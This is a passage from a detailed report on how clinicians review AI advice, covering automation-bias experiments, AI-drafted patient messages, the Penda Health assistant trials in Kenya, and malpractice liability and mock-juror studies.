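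Explaining the AI's predictions is another popular safeguard. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested it with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. They worked from written histories, test results and chest X-rays, first alone and then with an AI's predictions. Some also saw image-based explanations, which highlight the parts of an X-ray that influenced a prediction.

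| AI shown to the clinician | Change from 73% accuracy alone |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, but that could be due to chance, since the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of 7. A highlighted area on an X-ray shows which part of the image influenced the model but not why, and Pesapane warns that the highlighting can make a wrong answer more convincing.

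The harm from the biased model was about four times as large as the benefit from the standard model. On these figures, a tool without explanations would help overall if fewer than about one in five of its predictions were as misleading as the biased model's.

### When doctors do catch unsafe advice

Doctors did much better in an intensive care simulation reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put 38 physicians in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a colleague playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made up these recommendations, four of which were safe and two dangerous.

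The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes requests for a senior opinion, which would probably have led to a rejection. Junior physicians asked for help in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior physicians. The nurse then argued from a script for the unsafe dose and persuaded only 2 of the 38 physicians, both junior.

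The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, which is excellent, but they also stopped 29% of the safe ones. At those rates, review would reduce errors only if more than about a quarter of the recommendations were unsafe. That calculation is too harsh here because it counts every stopped safe recommendation as an error, when the physician may choose a dose that is just as good. Specialists don't agree on the best dose in sepsis, and the physicians' own first choices varied widely.

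Several features of the experiment made the dangerous advice easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and the physicians had committed to their own doses before they saw the AI's. They also knew the tool had been validated only on past records. Eye-tracking showed they looked at the AI's screen more when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't spend more time on its explanations or return to the patient's chart. They seem to have recognised a bad dose by comparing it with their own, without investigating how the AI arrived at it.

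### Failing to learn from patients' results

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors who at first accept a tool's mistakes notice when their patients' results contradict it. They used an invented disease and an invented drug. In the first experiment, 105 doctors each saw 60 imaginary patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

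The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The drug's effectiveness was therefore 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. The doctors treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other.

The doctors' own choices made the labels look right. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 19 of those 30 recovered, compared with about 14 of the 30 others. A typical doctor also left only three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how that group would have done without the drug.

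In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still rated its effectiveness at 68 for one group and 47 for the other. The AI's labels can explain the gap between those ratings, but not why both were so far above zero. Even without an AI, people often credit a treatment when most patients get better anyway.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been sensible at first, since the doctors knew nothing else about the disease and had been trained to respect established classifications. This defence is weaker for the ratings the doctors gave after seeing 60 results. In the first experiment, a doctor's attitude to AI didn't predict how much the labels influenced treatment, so choosing sceptical doctors might not have helped. In practice, a doctor would know more about each patient, but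 would also wait weeks for the results and see them mixed with those of many other treatments.

### How far the experiments reach into practice

Most of these experiments used far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate. The share of wrong advice was 30% in Dratsch and colleagues' study, a third in the intensive care simulation and half in the Pakistani trial. Taib and colleagues used a real product's mistakes, but chose the cases so that it had missed 14 of 40 cancers.

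Automation bias does less harm when the tool makes fewer errors. Suppose a tool misses 10 cancers in every 100. At the rates Taib and colleagues found, readers would catch about 7 of those 10 without the tool and 4 with it, so they would miss 3 more by using it. The tool would still be worth having if it helped them find more than 3 extra cancers among the other 90.

The Swedish mammography trial suggests that a good AI tool can help readers find more cancers overall, even though some readers may well miss a cancer because the AI didn't mark it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers that were found between screenings were no more common with AI support.

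When a tool is more accurate, wrongly rejecting its advice can become a bigger problem than wrongly accepting it. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, inexperienced radiologists accepted about 240 wrong suggestions and rejected about 140 correct ones per 1,000 mammograms. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had behaved the same way, they would have accepted 40 wrong suggestions and rejected about 190 correct ones.

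Experiments with frequent AI errors could underestimate how often doctors miss rare ones, because a doctor who has seen 200 correct outputs in a row has good reason to check the next one less carefully. Planted errors may also differ from real ones, because a tool is more likely to fail on difficult cases, where the doctor might have made the same mistake without the tool.

The primary care simulation, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, used the AI's own mistakes instead of planted ones and found no statistically significant automation bias. But the results are consistent with a wrong suggestion making physicians anywhere from 3 percentage points less likely to 37 points more likely to give that diagnosis, so there could have been no automation bias or a great deal of it. The AI still helped overall, as physicians included the right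 diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with it and 65% without it.

Written cases also leave out much of what protects patients, including the physical examination, colleagues and the chance to see the patient again. They leave out interruptions and time pressure too, so it is hard to say whether doctors would accept wrong advice more often or less often on a ward than in a written case.

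### Drafted messages and notes

Many American doctors now receive AI-drafted replies to messages that patients send through hospital websites. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 such messages. Four of the drafts contained false statements or omissions that could harm the patient.

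Depending on the draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct the error properly, which implies a catch rate of 25% to 35%. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), they submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician "sent" at least one reply with an error in it. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

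Staff in real clinics use these drafts much less readily. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* examined computer logs from 75 staff at a New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, which gave staff more to read. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found similarly low use in other live pilots, and clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts they used. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) adds that errors and unnecessary details can make that editing take longer.

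When staff use few drafts, fewer errors can reach patients, but a hospital can't tell from a usage log whether the drafts they used were right. Staff may choose the most accurate drafts, or just the ones that read most smoothly. The hospital could find out by having a clinician check a sample of sent replies against the patients' records.

Human review works better for dictated notes. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reviewer can compare the note with what was said, from memory or a recording. Omissions are still hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

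There is less evidence from live use about wrong clinical advice. Clinicians in the LungIMPACT trial could always see the software's findings, so the trial can't show how many of the software's missed cancers they would have caught without it.

### Loss of skill

Relying on a tool may also weaken the skills a doctor needs to check it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible growths during the procedure. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.

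Another study in the same review looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The share of patients with a detected adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez treats this as a warning sign that needs further testing, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. For example, the patients examined without the software in the later period may have had fewer adenomas.

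If the loss is real, the gain may still outweigh it while the software is running. The loss would matter when the software is unavailable or fails to mark a growth, because only the doctor can catch the growth then. Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out that researchers have barely begun to measure long-term loss of skill. It is therefore unclear how quickly it happens, whether practice would reverse it, or whether doctors who train with AI from the start will develop the skill at all.

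### Why the same doctors trust too much and too little

The same doctors often make both mistakes. The readers in Taib and colleagues' study missed cancers that the tool had not marked and dismissed some of its false alarms. The intensive care physicians let through 17% of the unsafe doses and stopped 29% of the safe ones. Signal detection theory would predict this for reviewers who can't reliably tell good advice from bad.

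Rainey, Bond and colleagues found in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) that distrusting an AI doesn't guarantee checking its advice well. They gave radiographers and students feedback from an AI that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 real examinations. The participants' trust fell during the study, even though nobody told them the correct diagnoses. The feedback still did not improve their accuracy when the AI was wrong.

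Expertise seems to protect doctors against wrong flags more than missing ones. The most experienced readers ignored aneurysms that the software had flagged wrongly, but readers with a median of 14 years' experience still overlooked breast cancers it had not marked. Both studies were small. Expertise also has a drawback, because people tend to distrust algorithms even after hearing that they are more accurate, and according to an August 2026 article in Medical Economics, this tendency is strongest in highly trained experts.

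Similarly, doctors who are already confident in a view tend to keep it, as the dermatologists did when they rejected nearly all conflicting advice. The doctors who faced an invented disease had no view of their own and followed the labels. In the primary care simulation, the AI raised accuracy by about 35 points among the physicians who did worst without it and made no clear difference among the best. Some of that gap is probably due to chance, because the researchers used the same unaided results to rank the physicians and to measure their improvement. Weaker physicians may benefit most from good advice but also have the most trouble recognising bad advice.

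Doctors reject correct advice and accept wrong advice partly because the tool's outputs are hard to check. When they can't check an output easily, they have to rely on their general impression of the tool, which leads them to reject the output after many false alarms and accept it after a long run of correct answers.

Doctors with heavy workloads are probably more likely to choose whichever response is quickest. Dismissing a drug alert and sending a drafted reply unchanged each take about a second, so a tired doctor could both reject a correct kidney warning and approve a faulty message. There is little direct evidence on the effect of workload. In the primary care simulation, the AI appeared to help less when physicians had handled more consultations in the previous two hours, but the difference could have been due to chance.

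## One assistant in Kenyan clinics, deployed three ways

Penda Health, a private social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried the same AI assistant in three ways. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for about three years and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor's approval. The assistant, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes on a patient to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and returns advice. From 2024 to 2025, the clinics and the model stayed largely the same, but the way the advice reached clinicians changed.

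### A button that clinicians had to press

In February 2024 Penda added a button to its electronic records. Clinicians who wanted advice pressed it and chose a long consultation, a short summary or a treatment plan. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians mostly chose the summary, which Penda had created after they complained that the long version took too long to read.

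In interviews, some clinicians said they used the button only for complex or unclear cases, and many skipped it when they felt confident. This can be a sensible use of time, but a clinician who mistakes a serious case for a simple one won't press the button, just as doctors sure of their diagnosis had no reason to consult the early diagnostic programs. Obong'o and colleagues therefore recommended tools that work without a request. However, interviews can't show how many mistakes clinicians made when they skipped the button.

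Even when clinicians asked for advice, they often didn't act on it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had requested the long consultation. The clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of these visits. They seem to have liked the advice anyway, since 99.5% of their ratings of the assistant were positive.

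The reviewers judged 115 of the outputs potentially harmful. Clinicians fully or partly adopted 58% of these, but followed only 22% of the beneficial advice. Taken at face value, these figures give a catch rate of 42% and a false-override rate of 78%, which is worse than rejecting advice at random.

The comparison is misleading, however. The researchers audited the outputs with the most serious safety concerns and found that most were failures to object, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen. Clinicians who changed nothing counted as adopting harmful advice after such an output, but as rejecting advice after a good suggestion. Both figures may therefore largely reflect a habit of leaving their notes unchanged.

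### Flags, coaching and a score for ignored alerts

In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that checks the notes automatically each time the clinician finishes a section. A green flag means no concern, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red flag opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to follow its advice. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer thought he had a cold, until she saw a yellow flag about his fast heart rate. She listened to his heart and heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

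*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much adjustment the flags needed. In early tests, the check ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Red flags for incomplete histories were so frequent that Penda relaxed the threshold to avoid alert fatigue.

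From the end of January to mid-April 2025, Penda showed the flags to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the flags they would have seen. The study covered 39,849 visits.

For the first month, clinicians received training but no further encouragement. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last flag for some part of the visit was still red. At the start, this share was 35–40% in both groups, so showing the flags made little difference. Penda's managers checked the red alerts and found most were sound.

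In March they began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. A respected colleague at each clinic coached the others, and training sessions went through real cases in which a red alert had improved a patient's care. Some clinicians usually wrote up visits after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so coaches taught them to do it before the patient left. Managers sent each clinician their left-in-red rate and their ranking among colleagues, which surprised many. The managers also praised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

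| | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Left in red, clinicians who saw the flags | 35–40% at the start | fell to 20% |
| Left in red, clinicians who did not | 35–40% at the start | 40% |
| Fewer diagnostic errors with flags | 6% | 16% |
| Fewer treatment errors with flags | 4% | 13% |

The error figures come from physicians who rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the flags. The figures are relative reductions, and imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%. The reductions in the first month were small enough that they could have been due to chance.

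Clinicians also seem to have learned from the flags. The share of visits in which the assistant's first check raised a red flag fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the flags, and stayed at 45–50% among those who didn't. But the share rose again towards the end among the clinicians who ignored the most alerts. Visits also took longer with the flags, typically 16 minutes instead of 13.

Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also made the software faster and adjusted the flags during the first month. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

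The left-in-red rate is also a poor measure of review. It falls whenever a clinician clears a red alert, whether or not the alert was right, so someone who obeyed every alert without thinking would get a perfect score. Penda's flags were informative, since physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red flag for treatment, compared with 34% that ended with a green one. Pressing clinicians to act on the flags therefore probably did more good than harm, but the same pressure to follow a less accurate tool would spread its mistakes.

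### The randomised trial

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes began four days after that study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the flags and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. They added no incentives or enforcement to make officers use the advice, although Penda's usual audits and performance feedback continued.

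The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result is compatible with anything from 45% lower odds to 8% higher.

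The raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions because the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the assistant and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

| Treatment failures | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
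| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

The assistant reduces failures at both clinics, but its overall failure rate looks worse because most of its patients attend the clinic where failure is more common. The trial's statistical model accounts for this by giving each clinic and each officer a separate underlying failure rate. Agweyu and colleagues did not publish the failure rate at each clinic, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

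The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it is based on only 196 failures, or about two per officer. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the assistant, but they are not independent confirmations, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Michigan Public reported the adjusted estimate as a "23% decrease in treatment failures", although the actual number of failures was slightly higher with the assistant.

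### What the officers did with red alerts

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated 91.8% of the advice safe and appropriate. Officers followed 19.5% of it fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. Agweyu and colleagues chart the responses by the quality of the advice.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
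|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate (918) | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral (40) | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

If only a complete refusal counts as an override, the officers' catch rate was 40% and their false-override rate was 22%, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. If partly following the advice also counts, the rates were 79% and 80%, which would mean they rejected most advice, whether good or bad. We can't tell from the data which description is fairer, because an officer who followed part of the advice may have dropped a dangerous suggestion or an essential one.

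Partial responses also account for 487 of the 716 decisions that the panel considered unjustified. In these cases, officers acted on some of the advice, but the panel thought they should have responded differently. The 71.6% figure therefore doesn't mean that officers dismissed most of the alerts.

Even on the more generous count, officers rejected 206 pieces of good advice and only 17 pieces of bad advice. Those numbers overstate the harm if some of the good advice was unnecessary, since a test can be safe and appropriate without changing the treatment. The officers had also seen the patients, while the panel worked from records. In the earlier rollout, one clinician complained of red flags for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. Still, the panel considered only 18 of the 232 complete refusals justified. A better model than GPT-4o could improve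 little on these alerts, because most of the loss came from good advice that officers didn't fully use.

Red alerts also can't show how often officers caught problems that the assistant missed. Researchers would have to review visits with green flags to find that out. Korom and colleagues' reviewers found a 34% treatment error rate in such visits, which suggests that the assistant left many problems for officers to catch.

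### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

The trial's panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With the assistant, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But the trial found no clear improvement in the correct use of antibiotics, the diagnosis of high blood pressure or the referral of malnourished children.

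The coached rollout didn't establish a benefit to patients either, so a lack of coaching may not be the explanation. In follow-up calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the flags said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Fewer than 40% of patients answered. Nobody has randomly assigned clinicians to use the assistant with or without coaching, so the effect of coaching on outcomes is unknown.

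Another possibility is that the assistant improved the notes more than the care. Officers could copy its suggestions into the record, and a reviewer who sees only the record can't tell whether the officer asked the right questions. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested this with a different assistant at two clinics in Nigeria in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026). Community health workers wrote a plan for each patient and could then revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician examined and treated the same patient, then rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

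The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the examining physician's. These workers train mainly for community outreach, so Penda's officers may choose better. But the result is a reason to be cautious about any study that judges care from notes, including both studies of the flags.

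Treatment failure is also a crude measure of the quality of care. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, and two weeks is too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure. In the coached rollout, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. An officer who rightly refuses to prescribe an antibiotic may therefore have more dissatisfied patients. Care in the comparison group may also have been unusually good, because many of its officers had probably learned from earlier versions of the assistant.

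Finally, the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. If the assistant prevented one failure in eight, similar to the reduction in treatment errors in the coached rollout, the rate would fall only to 1.75%. That is 12 fewer failures among 4,700 patients, a difference that chance often produces. Under the trial's own assumptions about statistical power and clustering, detecting a reduction that small would take roughly 140,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gave NPR a similar figure, 139,000. The team considered extending the trial to look for rarer and more serious outcomes, but decided against it because of cost and logistics.

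## What malpractice law makes costly for a clinician

Penda's managers judged clinicians partly on how often they cleared red alerts. A court may also judge how a clinician responded to an AI, but years later and only after a patient has been harmed. Clinicians who expect this may choose the response that is easiest to defend, which isn't always the best one for the patient.

### How a negligence case works

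Most malpractice suits are claims of negligence, in which the patient must prove duty, breach, causation and harm. Suppose a radiologist misses bleeding on a brain scan. The radiologist owed the patient a duty of care, and breached it if a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed. The breach must also have caused the patient harm, such as brain damage.

Causation can be the hardest part of a malpractice claim to prove. If prompt treatment would have saved only 30 in 100 patients from brain damage, a patient who was treated late would probably have suffered it anyway. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) reports that some legal systems, including those of France, Italy and many US states, allow compensation for the lost chance of recovery.

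The court decides whether there was a breach by comparing what the doctor did with the standard of care. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) describes this standard as the care that a competent physician in the same specialty would provide with the resources available. In the United States, each side hires medical experts to explain what such a physician would have done, and a jury decides which experts to believe. German courts instead routinely appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often settles the question (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*).

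For most of the twentieth century, legal scholars agreed that doctors met the legal standard of care if they did what doctors usually do. A leading treatise, quoted in Peters (2024), described the profession's privilege of "setting their own legal standards of conduct, merely by adopting their own practices". In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose summaries of the law influence judges, adopted a "reasonable physician" standard. Under it, usual practice informs the standard of care but does not determine it, according to UNLV's *Chapter 4.B.1*. States can choose whether to adopt the change. In *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) expect many courts to keep relying heavily on usual practice for now.

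### Eight ways a case with AI advice can end

Price and colleagues imagined a patient with ovarian cancer whose standard treatment is 15 mg of the drug bevacizumab per kilogram of body weight every three weeks. They varied whether an AI recommended that dose or a different one, whether its advice was right for this patient, and whether the doctor followed it. There were no court decisions on medical AI, so Price and colleagues used general legal principles to work out when the doctor would be liable, or legally responsible, for harm to the patient.

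| AI recommends | Advice is | Doctor | Patient | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Right | Follows it | Does well | No |
| Standard dose | Right | Rejects it | Harmed | Yes |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Follows it | Harmed | No |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Rejects it | Does well | No |
| Non-standard dose | Right | Follows it | Does well | No |
| Non-standard dose | Right | Rejects it | Harmed | No |
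| Non-standard dose | Wrong | Follows it | Harmed | Yes |
| Non-standard dose | Wrong | Rejects it | Does well | No |

The doctor is liable in only two cases, and in both the patient received a non-standard dose and was harmed. The AI's advice doesn't affect liability, because a doctor who chose the same dose without an AI would be equally liable. A doctor who harms a patient by rejecting correct but non-standard advice is not liable.

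The doctor can therefore avoid all legal risk by always giving the standard dose. Price and colleagues concluded that the safest way to use AI is as "a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes" (quoted in Ridley, *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*). They pointed out that this wastes much of the value of a tool that is better than the doctor, since such a tool is most useful when it recommends something the doctor would not have done.

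The caution that malpractice law encourages harms patients when an AI's unusual advice is usually right and protects them when it is usually wrong. Suppose an AI advises on 1,000 patients and recommends a non-standard dose for 100 of them, correctly for 70. Of its 900 standard recommendations, 30 are wrong. Doctors who always followed the AI would give 60 patients the wrong dose. Doctors who always gave the standard dose would avoid the 30 wrong non-standard doses but also reject the 70 correct ones, so 100 patients would get the wrong dose. If only 30 of the 100 non-standard recommendations were correct, always giving the standard dose would instead reduce the number of patients on the wrong dose from 100 to 60.

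In the first case, the doctor never considered whether the advice suited a particular patient, but the catch rate of 50% and false-override rate of 7% look like the result of genuine review.

### How leaving a tool unused could become negligent

Doctors who never use an AI tool are also safe from malpractice liability for now. According to Sánchez, failing to use medical AI is not yet negligent because using it is not yet customary. But a court could decide otherwise even before most doctors use such tools. In The T.J. Hooper, a court held tugboat owners liable for not equipping their tugs with working radios, even though carrying them was not yet customary.

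In March 1928 two tugs, including the *T. J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs on the route had heard a radio forecast and taken shelter. The crews of the *Hooper* and the other tug had brought their own radios, but the sets didn't work. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner partly responsible for the losses.

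Only one shipping line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner had broken no general custom. Hand answered that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must ultimately decide what care is required. A good radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it gave the barges great protection.

The Washington State Supreme Court applied this reasoning to doctors in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had been seeing her eye doctors since 1959, mostly about contact lenses. They first measured her eye pressure in 1968, when she was 32, and found glaucoma, which had already destroyed her peripheral vision. Experts for both sides agreed that eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them has the disease. The court still found the doctors negligent, since the test was simple, cheap and harmless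 and could have saved her sight. The same court later held in *Gates v. Jensen* that a new state law had not abolished this rule.

Robert Utter, one of the judges in Helling's case, agreed that she should win but thought it illogical to call doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession recommends. He preferred to hold them liable without finding them at fault. The majority also ignored the burden of false alarms. If the test wrongly flagged just 1% of healthy eyes, doctors would have to investigate about 250 people for each young patient with glaucoma.

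The court called the case unique, and few AI tools resemble a pressure test. The automated eye test for diabetic retinopathy probably comes closest, because it is quick and inexpensive and can prevent blindness. But a doctor could meet the same need by referring the patient to an eye specialist. A sepsis model that is wrong about most of the patients it flags would be a much weaker basis for suing a doctor who ignored it.

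If following AI advice becomes part of the standard of care, two results in the table could change. Doctors who follow wrong, non-standard advice could argue that competent doctors now rely on such tools, and those who reject correct, non-standard advice could become liable. The first change is likely to come sooner, because many courts protect doctors who follow an approach that a respectable minority of the profession still supports. For some years, then, doctors might avoid liability whether they follow the advice or reject it.

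### How mock jurors judge treatment decisions

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested whether ordinary people share the law's preference for standard care. In March 2020 they gave American adults a version of the ovarian cancer case. An approved AI, which the hospital used routinely, recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

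Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new American participants, German adults and German physicians. The physicians' answers matter because a German court would ask a physician, not a jury, whether the care was reasonable.

| Dose the patient received | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
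| Non-standard, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 study, participants rated doctors 1.22 points more reasonable when they followed the AI's advice, whichever dose the patient received. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.68 points. According to the table by Price and colleagues, a doctor who gives the standard dose against the AI's advice is not liable, while one who follows the AI to a harmful non-standard dose is. The participants, however, rated the second doctor slightly more reasonable.

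By 2023, the AI's support raised American participants' ratings of a doctor by only 0.42 points, and choosing the standard dose raised them by 0.29. Participants no longer clearly preferred either doctor. The only consistent result across the three newer groups was that participants rated doctors who rejected an AI's recommendation of standard care below those who followed it. On this evidence, jurors would punish doctors less severely for accepting unusual advice than the law's traditional rule suggests, but they would not punish them much for rejecting it either.

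The ratings are only a rough guide to verdicts. Nearly all were above the middle of the scale, so a lower rating does not necessarily mean a lost case. The 4,500 mg dose was five times the standard one, and in a real trial the patient's expert would explain how dangerous that could be. In the first experiment, a third of those who finished failed comprehension questions about the story, although including them did not change the results. The German physicians all came from four academic hospitals and may not be typical of the experts courts appoint.

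### When the AI flagged what the radiologist missed

Diagnosis exposes a doctor to more risk because there is no standard answer to fall back on. Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied this in 2025 with 1,334 American adults. Each read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer, then answered one question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (as given in Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)*). A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff.

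The participants read one of five versions. The figures come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What participants read about the AI | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also found nothing, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
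| It flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It flagged the abnormality, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Support for the plaintiff was 17 percentage points higher in the brain case and 14 points higher in the cancer case when an AI had flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed. An AI that had also missed it did not clearly protect the radiologist. Hindsight may explain part of this. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, wrote that once someone points out an abnormality, jurors can see it for themselves and struggle to excuse an expert who missed it. When an AI has flagged the scan, the plaintiff can also argue that the radiologist already had the answer.

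Telling participants the AI's error rates greatly helped the radiologist in the brain case, but the effect in the cancer case was small enough that it could be due to chance. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggested that people tend to think of AI as magic and are more forgiving once they learn that it makes mistakes.

That sympathy is not always deserved. If half of an AI's flags are correct, a flagged patient has an even chance of a brain bleed, which is a strong reason to look again. In practice, many flags deserve much less attention, including most of the disputed nodule flags in LungIMPACT. A hospital that measures how often its own tool is wrong could therefore give its doctors better information and a better defence.

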